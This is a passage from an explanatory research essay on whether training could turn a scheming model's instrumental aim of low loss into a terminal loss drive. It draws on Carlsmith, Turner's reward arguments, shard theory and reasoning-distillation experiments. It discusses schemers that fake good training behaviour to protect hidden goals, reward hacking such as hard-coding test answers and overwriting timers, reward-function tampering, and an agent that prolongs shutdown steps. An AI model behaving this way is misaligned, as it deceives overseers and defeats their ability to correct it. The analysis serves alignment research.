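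The outcome also depends on slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the best possible performance before training corrects it. A saving of 0.1% matters only if training is sensitive to differences that small. Carlsmith thought other factors could easily outweigh them, such as how early the developers stop training or how much written reasoning they allow the model. With enough slack, the entire chain of reasoning could survive because removing it would improve performance too little to matter in training.

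### A conclusion without its premises

The clearest version of step 6 is in one of Carlsmith's footnotes. A schemer may have to check for opportunities repeatedly, but it could store the conclusion "do well in training" and reuse it. Carlsmith suggested that once the stored conclusion was producing good behaviour, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goals that had led to it. Carlsmith added that the model might not store the conclusion, since it could derive it again whenever it needed to.

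Whether the result would be a loss drive depends on how the rest of the network uses the stored conclusion. If the network uses "do well in training" as a target and computes what each situation requires, it has a loss drive and would exploit the buggy scoring script. If the stored conclusion only switches on the usual coding routines, it is always on and as redundant as the "yes" in the circuit. Animals show a similar contrast between a cached value for a lever press and a cached value for a cue.

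Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training would change a successful schemer's goal very little, because once the model is fully playing along, its goal doesn't affect its outputs. They acknowledged that the goal could still change through random drift or implicit penalties on running time or description length. Carlsmith's footnote discusses what those penalties might do.

Drift could also turn G into something else without any speed pressure. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that a schemer whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples would do equally well in training, so nothing stops gradient descent from changing one into the other. Drift could also change a schemer into a model that cares about its score, although Carlsmith thought switching between schemers' goals would be especially easy.

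This creates a problem for step 2. A model with enough knowledge of training to scheme might also predict that training will replace G. It would then have less reason to aim for low loss, because low loss would no longer protect its goals. It might still aim for low loss if refusing would change its goals even more.

### Loving the bricks or loving the machine

To show how a means could become an end, Carlsmith imagined an altruist with no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers the altruist billions of dollars to spend on good causes if the altruist first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. During the stacking, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain. When the work goes better than expected, the machine makes the brain more likely to do the same again, and when it goes worse, less likely.

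If training leaves a schemer's goals alone, the altruist should accept the offer. They only have to stack bricks as well as they can, and the machine will improve their skills without changing their values. Carlsmith doubted that their values would stay the same. He expected a million years of this training to teach someone to love good stacking and feel revulsion at a badly placed brick. His doubt is strongest if skills and values are not cleanly separate, because the machine then can't improve skills without also changing values.

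Carlsmith mentions two ways the altruist could be lost, by becoming obsessed with stacking bricks or with seizing control of the machine that scores the stacks. Someone who wanted the machine would care about the score and would gladly have it record perfect stacks when there were no bricks at all, which would horrify someone who loved bricks. Step 6 needs the altruist to come out wanting the machine, but everything Carlsmith describes them learning is about bricks, and nothing in the story explains why they would come to care more about the score than about stacking bricks well.

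A predictor that valued its means for their own sake would care about getting the text right. This would be a real goal that could apply to every kind of text, so "task heuristic" is the wrong name for it. It isn't a drive toward low loss either, because a predictor with this goal keeps its probability on `i` when the script has a bug. Compression could therefore turn a means into an end and still leave a model that doesn't care about its loss.

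In a variation on the story, an animal rights activist takes a job on a factory farm, planning to donate the wages, and the machine adjusts their brain to make them a more efficient worker. Carlsmith expected the activist to become less sensitive to the animals but could imagine them still donating the money at the end. A predictor that changed in the same way would acquire habits for handling text and keep G.

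In the "not your passion" argument, Carlsmith also compared two equally able brick-stackers. One works for money to spend on making paperclips, their real passion, while the other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith bet that the brick-lover would do better, because they would pick up many small tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. If the same is true of models, training should favour those that care more directly about what it rewards.

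A third stacker might care only about the reading on the machine. This person still has to work out which stacks will raise the reading, much as the paperclip-lover has to work out which stacks will get them paid. Their chain of reasoning is one step shorter, but bricks are still only a means. The brick-lover is the one with the advantage of loving the work, and that advantage comes from the local habits and tastes that make up a kludge.

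Carlsmith put little weight on this argument. People would struggle to keep up a purely practical motive for a million years because they get bored and tired and want to do other things, but a model may not have these problems. Plenty of people also do excellent work for money, and not all of the richest people are passionate about money.

### What would follow if a means became an end

An agent that cares even slightly about a means as an end in itself can fail badly at the goal the means used to serve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for an AI agent that learns what a person wants from their choices. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, the agent may conclude that they like vegetables. It has then confused the reward of a state, which is how good the state is in itself, with its value, which also includes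 what the state leads to.

Their main example has three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, the means has a reward of −1, and the end has a large reward, say 20. The agent must pass through the means to reach the end, and after the end it returns to the ordinary state. In each state it can try to move on or stay put. Suppose its attempts to leave the ordinary state succeed one time in a hundred. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a step.

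Suppose the agent's learned reward function gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full cycle then appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 a step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues define the learned reward function as a mixture of true reward and value, up to shifting and scaling. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets the worst possible result if the end is rewarding enough and leaving the ordinary state takes long enough.

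The trouble arises when the environment lets the agent reach the end only rarely but return to the means without limit, although the means has little worth in itself. In the paper's real example, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent has to use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. The learned function rewarded it for being near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The paper also describes an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the agent receives reward for each step toward shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

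These results are about people's goals and the reward functions that developers learn from them, so they apply to the predictor only by analogy. If compression left the code model with G and also a slight terminal interest in low loss, the model might steer toward boilerplate in every code editor session, even if programmers then gave up on it and this set back G. Steering lowers loss right away, while having many copies running is five years off, so a drive much weaker than the one in step 7 could be enough to cause this behavior.

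## The reply from 2022 that training strengthens whatever computation produced the output

The argument for a loss drive assumes that a score is a natural thing for a trained model to want. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejected the same assumption about reward. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and Turner thought many researchers had wrongly inferred from this that a trained agent wants reward. Reward changes the agent's weights, and whether the agent wants reward depends on what those changes produce. Turner expected them mostly to produce something else.

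### What reward does to the weights

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which developers also use on language models. A policy is whatever gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, that is the network itself. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, repeats four steps:

1. In situation s, the network gives each action a a probability, π(a|s).
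2. The agent draws an action according to those probabilities and carries it out.
3. A grader gives the result a reward, R.
4. The training program changes the weights, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here α is a small step size. The last factor is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the log probability of the chosen action would rise if that weight increased. Reward only multiplies this list, so it scales the step and reverses it when negative. The network and the action it took determine everything else about the direction. Averaged over many attempts, these steps raise the expected reward.

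Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and assigns a probability of 0.6 to fixing the bug, 0.3 to deleting the test and 0.1 to giving up. It fixes the bug and receives a reward of 1. The slopes of the log probability of fixing the bug with respect to the three raw scores are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, so the update makes fixing the bug more likely and the alternatives less likely. A reward of 2 would double the step, and a reward of 0 would leave the weights unchanged. If the agent had deleted the test and received a reward of 1, the slopes for that action would have been −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1, and the update would have made the agent more likely to delete tests, whatever its reason for deleting this one.

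The training program passes these slopes back through the network using the chain rule. It then adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to that weight would have moved the scores on this occasion. If part of the network was switched off, small changes to its weights would not have moved the scores, so those weights stay the same. In this sense, training strengthens the computations that ran. The network never receives R in this procedure, and it can get a high reward without representing reward.

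Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew this as a general statement in November 2022. The revised post says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This looser wording is safer because an update can also create new connections. If the model represented something that had no effect on its action, the gradient on a link from that representation to the action may still be large, and the update will start to form that link.

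Many methods also subtract a prediction of the reward from R, so that an action counts as good only if it does better than expected. A second network often makes that prediction, and it may share weights with the policy. If it does, the policy contains information about expected reward, but it doesn't necessarily use that information to choose actions.

### Why Turner did not expect reward to become the goal

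Turner's main example is an evening out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as expecting to have fun with friends, remembering that the pizza shop is nearby, and deciding to take out your wallet at the till. None of these is about reward, so strengthening them produces someone who likes friends and pizza. But if the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would strengthen that thought too.

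Turner then replaced the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", to remove the suggestion of pleasure. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no reason to want that, because its past updates strengthened thoughts about trash. It has a reason to avoid the button, since a robot obsessed with the button would leave the trash on the floor. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, remarked that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. The robot would then be seeking power rather than reward, which is closer to scheming than to a loss drive.

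One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner's first answer was that, by the same argument, evolution should have produced people who want genetic fitness, and it didn't. His second answer used the example of a robot that earns reward only by reaching a goal, which is the only red object in the room. Training then selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post from December 2022, explains the coin-collecting agent in the same way. The rewards selected for both "move toward the coin" and "always move right", so we don't need to suppose that the agent wanted the coin and then changed its mind.

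This answer removes one reason to expect a reward-seeker, but it doesn't favour any particular alternative. If selection is equally strong for everything that accompanies reward, the agent could still end up seeking reward itself. To show that this is unlikely, Turner needs the earlier point about which thoughts the agent is having.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to reach the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If there were an enormously rewarding drug on the far side of the world, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner replied that such proofs need conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, which would kill most of them quickly. Such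 a proof would matter less for a predictor anyway, because it would show that the finished model gives the right probabilities, and a schemer, a model with a loss drive and a kludge could all do that.

Human behavior doesn't fit Turner's view well, as Turner partly acknowledged. Turner guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza itself over pizza that gave them no pleasure, which is close to choosing reward over the task. Turner concluded that capable agents would probably care about reward to some extent, but that it would be secondary to things like trash, friends and pizza.

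### The same update for a predictor

A predictor gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the actual next token is y, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To find how the loss changes with each score, differentiate the two terms separately. The first contributes −1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. So

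∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the actual token, and pᵢ otherwise

These are the slopes from the earlier example, which were −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three words.

In ordinary pretraining, the training program can compute those four numbers from just the model's probabilities and the identity of the actual token. It could skip calculating the loss, 0.82, and the weights would change in the same way. Adding 100 to the loss at every position wouldn't affect the weight changes either. The network also doesn't receive the loss as an input.

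Lowering −ln p_y is the same as raising ln p_y, so a step of prediction training is a policy-gradient step in which the action is the actual next token and the reward is always 1. The argument about reward therefore applies to loss almost unchanged. The main difference is that a high reward can make a reinforcement learning step large, whereas a prediction step is larger when the model gave the actual token a low probability, because 1 − p_y is then larger.

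Turner explicitly extended the point to loss, writing that a loss signal also reshapes the network without specifying what it should value. In a separate essay on the uses of the word "loss", Turner distinguished the mathematical function and the physical quantity in the training machine from an agent's desire to minimize loss, and advised against saying that a loss function "represents" a goal. On the podcast AXRP, Pope applied the point to OpenAI's GPT-4. He said that its developers trained it by minimizing predictive loss, but that GPT-4 did not have this as a goal, unless perhaps someone prompted it in a very strange way.

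The derivation shows that a network can learn to predict without access to its loss. This doesn't establish Pope's claim, because a network that has learned the concept of loss from text about machine learning might still use that concept to choose its outputs.

### Shards and the shortened chain

Pope and Turner's shard theory holds that reinforcement builds influences on decisions that are active in particular situations, rather than a desire for reward. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone whose reward circuits fire when a friend smiles. The brain credits the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and strengthens and generalizes them. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which favors certain plans when friends are around or come to mind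 but has little effect on tasks like filing tax returns.

New shards tend to build on concepts the learner already has. In Turner's example, someone who already runs away from wolves is frightened by a bear, and finds it easier to learn to run from large furry animals in general than to learn a separate rule for bears. A shard can therefore apply well beyond the events that formed it. It can also support planning. In Pope and Turner's account, a child's juice shard favours whatever plan the child expects to lead to juice, including plans the child has never tried. This makes some shards more flexible than a task heuristic such as writing `i` after an opening bracket.

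On AXRP, Pope compared human learning with the training of language models. The brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory input and to a lesser extent from reward, much as a language model learns first from text and then from reinforcement. If that is right, people are an example of what prediction training can produce, and hardly anyone wants low prediction error for its own sake. Someone who did would be happy in a dark, silent room, where sensory input is easy to predict. This is the closest the reply comes to evidence about loss rather than reward, although human reward circuits might be masking whatever prediction alone would have produced.

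Pope and Turner didn't present their theory as an account of compression, but it suggests a prediction about the model that writes `i` in the brackets because low loss serves G. The model's knowledge of loops produces the correct `i`, and each update strengthens the connection between the loop and `i`. As that connection improves, the reasoning about loss becomes less necessary. Once that reasoning disappears, the remaining computation is the step nearest the output, which is a task heuristic.

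The mathematics supports this only under certain conditions. Suppose the score for `i` in a loop is a × b + c. The product a × b is the route through a thought about the loss. The link from the loop to the thought that `i` would lower the loss has strength a, and the link from that thought to the output has strength b. The direct route from the loop to `i` has strength c. The slope of the score with respect to a is b, with respect to b is a, and with respect to c is 1. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1.

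| Starting strengths | Gain on the route through loss | Gain on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5, c = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| a = b = 2, c = 0 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The direct route grows about twice as fast when the links through loss are weak, but the route through loss grows more than eight times as fast when those links are already strong. The chain rule gives credit to every link that affected the output, with no extra credit for the last one. In this example the update strengthens both routes, so the longer one, through loss, won't disappear unless something else removes it, such as a penalty on large weights or competition for the network's capacity.

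A better reason to expect heuristics is that a belief like "low loss is useful" is the same at every token, so it can't determine whether the model should write `i` or `0`. If the belief fed straight into the output scores, it would have the same effect on `i` in a Python loop as in a wedding speech. Training would adjust that effect only until the model predicted `i` about as often as it occurs in the data overall, and then the upward and downward updates would cancel. Training could strengthen the belief further, but only if the belief controlled other computations that do depend on the text, for instance by switching on more careful reasoning at hard tokens.

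### When a model already thinks about its score

Turner's second pizza-eater, who is thinking about reward circuitry, is like the hypothetical predictor in that both already choose what to do by thinking about the score. Turner agreed that updates would then push the person toward caring about reward for its own sake, and described this as the most direct way to become a reward optimizer. A footnote adds that the person was also thinking about the shop and the food, so the brain would strengthen those thoughts as well. Training would likewise strengthen both the predictor's reasoning about loss and its knowledge of loops. The 2022 reply therefore mostly denies that models would start out with the kind of reasoning that the argument for a loss drive assumes, and doesn't refute the argument itself.

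In 2022 Turner asked why a robot early in training would think "if I put the trash away, I'll get reward" any more than "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". In 2025 Turner added a correction, noting that a language model has learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could well have the first thought, and reinforcement could strengthen it. A later essay by Turner withdraws the old argument entirely and gives two other reasons why reward optimization seems more likely than in 2022. Models may have learned from text that smart AIs seek reward and then behave that way, and developers could probably get a model to prioritize reward by telling it to.

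The withdrawn argument works better for pretraining than for the setting Turner designed it for. A network begins pretraining with random weights and has to learn a great deal about language before it can understand a description of its own training. By then it will have seen a huge number of loops. If it already gives `i` a probability of 0.99, the slope at that token is only −0.01, so training there would do little to strengthen a new line of reasoning about loss. At tokens that remain hard, such as the next step of a difficult proof, the slopes stay large, and training could still strengthen such reasoning even if it appears late.

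Varied training data, however, could favor a computation about loss over narrower skills. Turner noted in the original post that if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen each maze skill. Redwood Research likewise suggests that training strengthens widely applicable patterns in more circumstances. Web text is about as varied as training data gets. If a loop over `i` accounted for one token in 100,000, training would have 100,000 times as many chances to strengthen a computation about loss that helped everywhere as to strengthen the rule for loops. But training would strengthen that computation only where it helped. Turner also pointed out that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do all the different activities. A general interest in getting the text right would apply to every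 token too.

### Planners, and networks that learn to learn

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods change what an agent tends to do without building an explicit model of what its actions lead to, whereas a model-based agent works like the planner in the rat studies. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes the action with the highest expected reward, does maximize reward, but doubted that practical training produces anything like it.

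Turner judged whether an agent is a reward optimizer by how much of its computation goes into searching when it acts. He didn't count AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because its search relies on a network's estimates of how good a position is. One contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* disagreed, counting both AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo as reward optimizers. These programs choose moves by estimated chance of winning plus a bonus for exploring, and winning earns the reward.

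The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the same discussion that the limit to model-free methods doesn't rescue the claim, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan. The example is a machine with two levers, of which one pays 1 and the other pays 0:

- A simple network with no input learns through REINFORCE to pull the left lever, which pays. The experimenter stops training and swaps the levers. The network goes on pulling left, and even if training resumes, it takes a long time to change.
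- A network with memory receives a record of its past rewards and trains by the same method, with the levers swapping from time to time. After a swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches. Its weights haven't changed.

The first network has learned a habit, while the second behaves as though it had a model of the machine and was trying to get reward. REINFORCE doesn't represent levers or swaps, but it has trained a network that acts as if it does. Gwern compared this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can try to win at Go.

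This shows that Turner's conclusion can't follow from the form of the update alone. It is weaker evidence that a network would come to value reward for its own sake. The second network gets its rewards as input, and in its small environment they are the only sign of which lever produces them. An agent that could see which lever was connected would have less need to track reward.

Language models also adapt without any change to their weights. If a file uses `idx` where most programmers write `i`, a model soon predicts `idx`. The model receives each actual token after predicting it and can use some of its earlier internal computations, so in principle it could estimate how well it has been predicting. But it can adapt without estimating its loss, because the file shows which name to use and the model can infer what sort of programmer wrote it. Gwern also argued that enough data and computation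 make a network agentic whether developers use PPO or prediction, because it learns to imitate the agents who wrote the text. Such an agent would have the writers' goals, which rarely include lowering a language model's loss.

Gwern's example also contains a case of compression. Once the second network has solved the problem, a one-line rule can replace it: keep pulling the same lever while recent rewards are good, otherwise switch. The rule saves millions of operations per decision. It still responds to reward, but it contains no plan and would be useless on any other machine. A compressed computation can therefore track reward without being a loss drive, which has to work across contexts.

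Another participant in the discussion, who had researched dopamine and human decisions, thought that people pursue reward, but badly. They imagine a few vivid consequences and roughly average how good those feel, so the thought of abandoning their families outweighs a lifetime of simulated bliss. The participant predicted that a more capable planner would calculate expected reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly. This prediction assumes that the planner chooses by expected reward, because a planner that cares about putting trash away would use better planning to do that more effectively.

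### Reward hacking

By 2025, language models often found ways to score well without doing what their users wanted, and people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all. Turner answered no, because "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, and Turner thought practically all the known cases were specification gaming. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests instead of writing the function. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible integer.

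We can explain specification gaming by policy-gradient updates without assuming that the model desires reward. If a model hard-codes an answer and the tests pass, the update makes hard-coding more likely, whether the model was thinking about its reward, the tests or finishing quickly.

A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive evidence of what it values. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for itself, and only this would contradict Turner's claim. It may instead want reward for some other purpose, as a schemer does, so the sentence is ambiguous even when taken at face value. The model may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk about reward in its training text.

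For direct evidence, Turner cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did this in well under 1% of trials, which suggests that it had no strong, general goal of raising its reward by any means. But tampering is a drastic step, and a model might avoid it because of its safety training or because it didn't detect the opportunity. Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering.

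Turner also set out what would count as a refutation. A system would have to choose reward over the task, which is Turner's 2022 criterion, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Standard reinforcement learning would have to produce this behaviour without instructing the model to maximize reward or giving it examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

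Commenters on the forum version of the essay *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* questioned whether tampering with a measurement is so distinct from meeting a specification in an unintended way. One described a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero, which could count as either. Another preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. On that reading, the model changed the reward function's input but not the reward function itself.

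A third commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 did want to "solve the task" in some weak sense. In the commenter's view, it would do odd things that training had never rewarded, including tampering with test code, if they fit its idea of a solution. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, or that it wanted to solve tasks far beyond certain kinds of coding. That describes a shard aimed at something closer to the score than to what the user meant.

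Turner's last condition also makes the refutation stricter than the dispute about loss requires. If a predictor puts its probability on `0` because a buggy script will count it as correct, it hasn't changed the script, but it has chosen its output based on how the script will score it. OpenAI researchers set out to measure this kind of sensitivity in 2026. A model could show it in every context and have a loss drive without ever meeting Turner's condition.

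### Whether a network has a place for a goal

Anyone who says that training removes G and leaves low loss as the new goal is assuming that a network stores its goals separately. Carlsmith calls this the clean picture in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In this picture, a model has a "goal slot" and an engine that uses its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan to pursue whatever is in the slot. Training can change the contents of the slot without changing the engine. In the messy picture, the model's apparent goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and local desires, with no clear boundary between what it wants, what it believes and what it can do.

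Carlsmith suspected that people fall somewhere between general reasoning and local heuristics. They can reason their way through unfamiliar tasks, which suggests a general-purpose system, but they also follow heuristics, as when they grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts often does better than one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith drew much the same lesson as the 2019 work on learned optimization, that explicit reasoning is more useful when tasks vary, while local heuristics suit tasks that need speed.

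Compression toward a loss drive is easiest to imagine in a clean model. Training would only have to delete G, the reason for pursuing low loss, and the engine would go on working out how to achieve it. In a messy model, the reasoning about loss would be mixed up with particular kinds of text, so there may be no single place where "low loss" could remain after G has gone. Shortening that reasoning could leave something different for each kind of text. For example, one shard might track test results in code while another imitates a novelist's style.

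But messiness also counts against the dispute's premise, a model that predicts well only because it has worked out that low loss serves G. Such a model must be able to stop predicting well when that reasoning no longer holds. Carlsmith made this point about schemers, whose good behaviour can't all be hard-coded because they have to be ready to abandon it. A schemer may therefore need cleaner goals than a model that is merely helpful. If pretrained networks are messy throughout, the full chain of reasoning from G to the output may never form, and training would have nothing to compress.

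The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. A plant's genes for chlorophyll came early, and so much now depends on them that evolution can't easily replace them. If we sorted the plant's genes into terminal ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake, and instrumental ones, which help to pass those on, the chlorophyll genes would wrongly look terminal, because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help to spread them. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People develop strategies to serve their early values, those strategies become entrenched, and further strategies build on them.

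This would make the move from means to end a matter of degree, but the distinction would still be useful. The retirement notice would still separate a code model that treats low loss as a means to G from one that treats it as an end. Strategies also don't always become ends. For example, some people never grow fond of their jobs.

Ngo's analogy does suggest asking what else in the network depends on the aim for low loss. In pretraining, the rules for brackets and loops come first, like chlorophyll. An aim for low loss that developed later would rely on these rules. Because the rules wouldn't depend on the aim, training could remove it without doing much damage. A model that learns many of its skills after it has begun to reason about its score, as could happen in a long run of reinforcement learning, might build those skills on that reasoning. Removing the reasoning would do more damage,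 so it would be more likely to last.

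## Experiments that compress reasoning or search into a network

Several groups have trained networks to work without written reasoning steps or a search through future moves, mostly to reduce the compute they need. Their experiments show what training can preserve once those steps or that search are removed. None of the experiments starts with a model that predicts well in order to achieve a further goal. They remove reasoning about how to do a task, such as multiplying two numbers, while the dispute about loss concerns reasoning about why to do it well. In the code example, they compress the knowledge that puts `i` in the brackets, and nothing in them corresponds to G.

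### Deleting written steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught small language models to multiply and then took away their working. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps that a model writes before its answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. Training went as follows:

1. The model learned to predict the working, z₁ to z_m, and the answer, y, from the question, x. Its loss was −ln P(y, z₁, …, z_m | x).
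2. The training program deleted the first s tokens of the working and trained the model on the rest, with the loss −ln P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).
3. The program kept raising s until no working remained and the loss was just −ln P(y | x).

The working for two seven-digit numbers takes 148 tokens. The program deleted about 8 of them per pass through the data, so removing them all took roughly 19 passes. The table gives the share of correct answers for models that wrote out their working, models that lost it gradually, and models that trained on answers alone.

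| Task and model | Written working | Working removed gradually | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| School maths problems, GPT-2 Small | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| School maths problems, Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| School maths problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

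The training methods in the last two columns end with the same loss function, but their nine-digit results differ sharply. GPT-2 Small learned nothing useful from answers alone, but could multiply almost perfectly if it had learned the steps first. So what a network computes after compression can depend on what it computed before, even when the final objective doesn't include the earlier reasoning. Both sides of the dispute about loss need something like this to be true, since they expect a model that once reasoned about its loss to end up different from one that never did.

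Deng and colleagues trained with ordinary log loss on tokens, so their result bears more directly on prediction training than findings about reward do. But they chose which intermediate reasoning steps to delete, so the experiment is no evidence that gradient descent would have dropped those steps for being slow.

Compression also had limits. On the school maths problems, GPT-2 Small kept about 61% of the advantage that written working gave it over answers alone, Mistral kept 43%, and Phi-3 kept 7%. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the working for eleven-digit numbers. When Deng and colleagues left part of it in place, the model got more than 70% of answers right and ran four times as fast as with the full working. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 made the seven-digit results worse.

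We can't tell from these scores what replaced the written working. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal computation of a small network that had learned by the same method. The network stored products of pairs of digits and retrieved them to compute later digits, so it was still doing something much like the working it no longer wrote out.

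Later methods often replace written reasoning steps with internal ones. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares several of these methods by what they supervise during training. Coconut supervises only the answer, while CODI trains the model to match a whole course of reasoning. SIM-CoT supervises each internal step, which makes training more stable. These methods are designed to shorten the text while keeping the reasoning.

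### Training on the answers that reasoning produced

A model can also learn from the results of its reasoning without training on the steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat rephrase each question in more detail and then answer the new version. They repeated this eight times per question, kept the majority answer, and discarded questions without one. Then they trained the same model to give the majority answer directly.

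One task was to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% with rephrasing. After training on 200 problems, it got 98.0% right without rephrasing. This is so much better than the model did with rephrasing that it can't simply have absorbed the reasoning in those answers. A majority vote had removed many of the wrong answers from the training data, and without that filter the trained model scored 87.5%. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, reached 69.5%. Rephrasing mainly supplied good examples, which the model learned to fit in its own way.

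On a second task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after various people had flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy was 56.1% for direct answers, 77.2% for the rephrasing method, and 75.7% for the trained model. Adding a short instruction such as "Flip means reverse" raised the accuracy of direct answers to 66.8%, so about half the benefit of rephrasing may have come from clarifying one ambiguous word, which a model no longer needs to do once it has learned the word's meaning.

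In the experiment closest to the dispute, the intermediate step has a purpose of its own. Yu and colleagues gave a model trivia questions that included a misleading opinion. Having the model first rewrite each question to remove the opinion raised accuracy from 51.6% to 76.0%. A model trained only on the resulting answers reached 81.3% with about a third as many tokens as the rewriting method. It resisted the opinion without rewriting the question. The model may have learned to disregard irrelevant opinions in general, or only to ignore the kind of sentence that appeared in the training questions. Testing it on more questions of that kind can't show which, because accuracy would be the same either way.

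The method failed on complex maths problems, where the model still needed its written steps. If the reasoning from G to low loss were that demanding, training could not easily compress it into a single pass either. But that reasoning is probably more like working out what "flip" means, where the model can store the conclusion once it has reached it.

### Chess without search

Chess programs usually choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to compress that search into a network. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win. They then trained networks to predict these estimates from the position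 and the move, without searching.

The network outputs probabilities over 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, a separate program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, which memory alone can't explain because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in its training data.

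The network still did not capture all of the search. In a tournament among the programs, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against that version. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters had raised its rating by only 40 points. Other chess programs also play much better when they add search to a trained network. AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 by itself and 2470 with 400 simulated continuations per move.

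The aim of winning is in the program that picks the move with the highest number, not in the network that supplies the numbers. If the program picked the lowest number, the same network would help it lose. A programmer who wanted Stockfish to keep its queen for as long as possible could change how it scores positions, and its search would find moves for the new aim. The network would need new training, because it stores how good each move is for winning, much like the cached value of a lever press in the rat model, and not how to work out what a move is good for.

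The chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues is a clear case of training that turns a goal-directed process into a predictor with no goal of its own. The same may not happen in language models. The chess network's input is only a board and a move, with no information about training, so it could never have formed a drive toward low loss. Ruoss and colleagues also placed the choice of move outside the network, whereas a language model acting as an agent has to choose its own actions.

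### Heuristics and look-ahead in the same network

A network that plays well without external search could be using many rules of thumb or looking ahead internally. Evidence from inside trained networks supports both possibilities.

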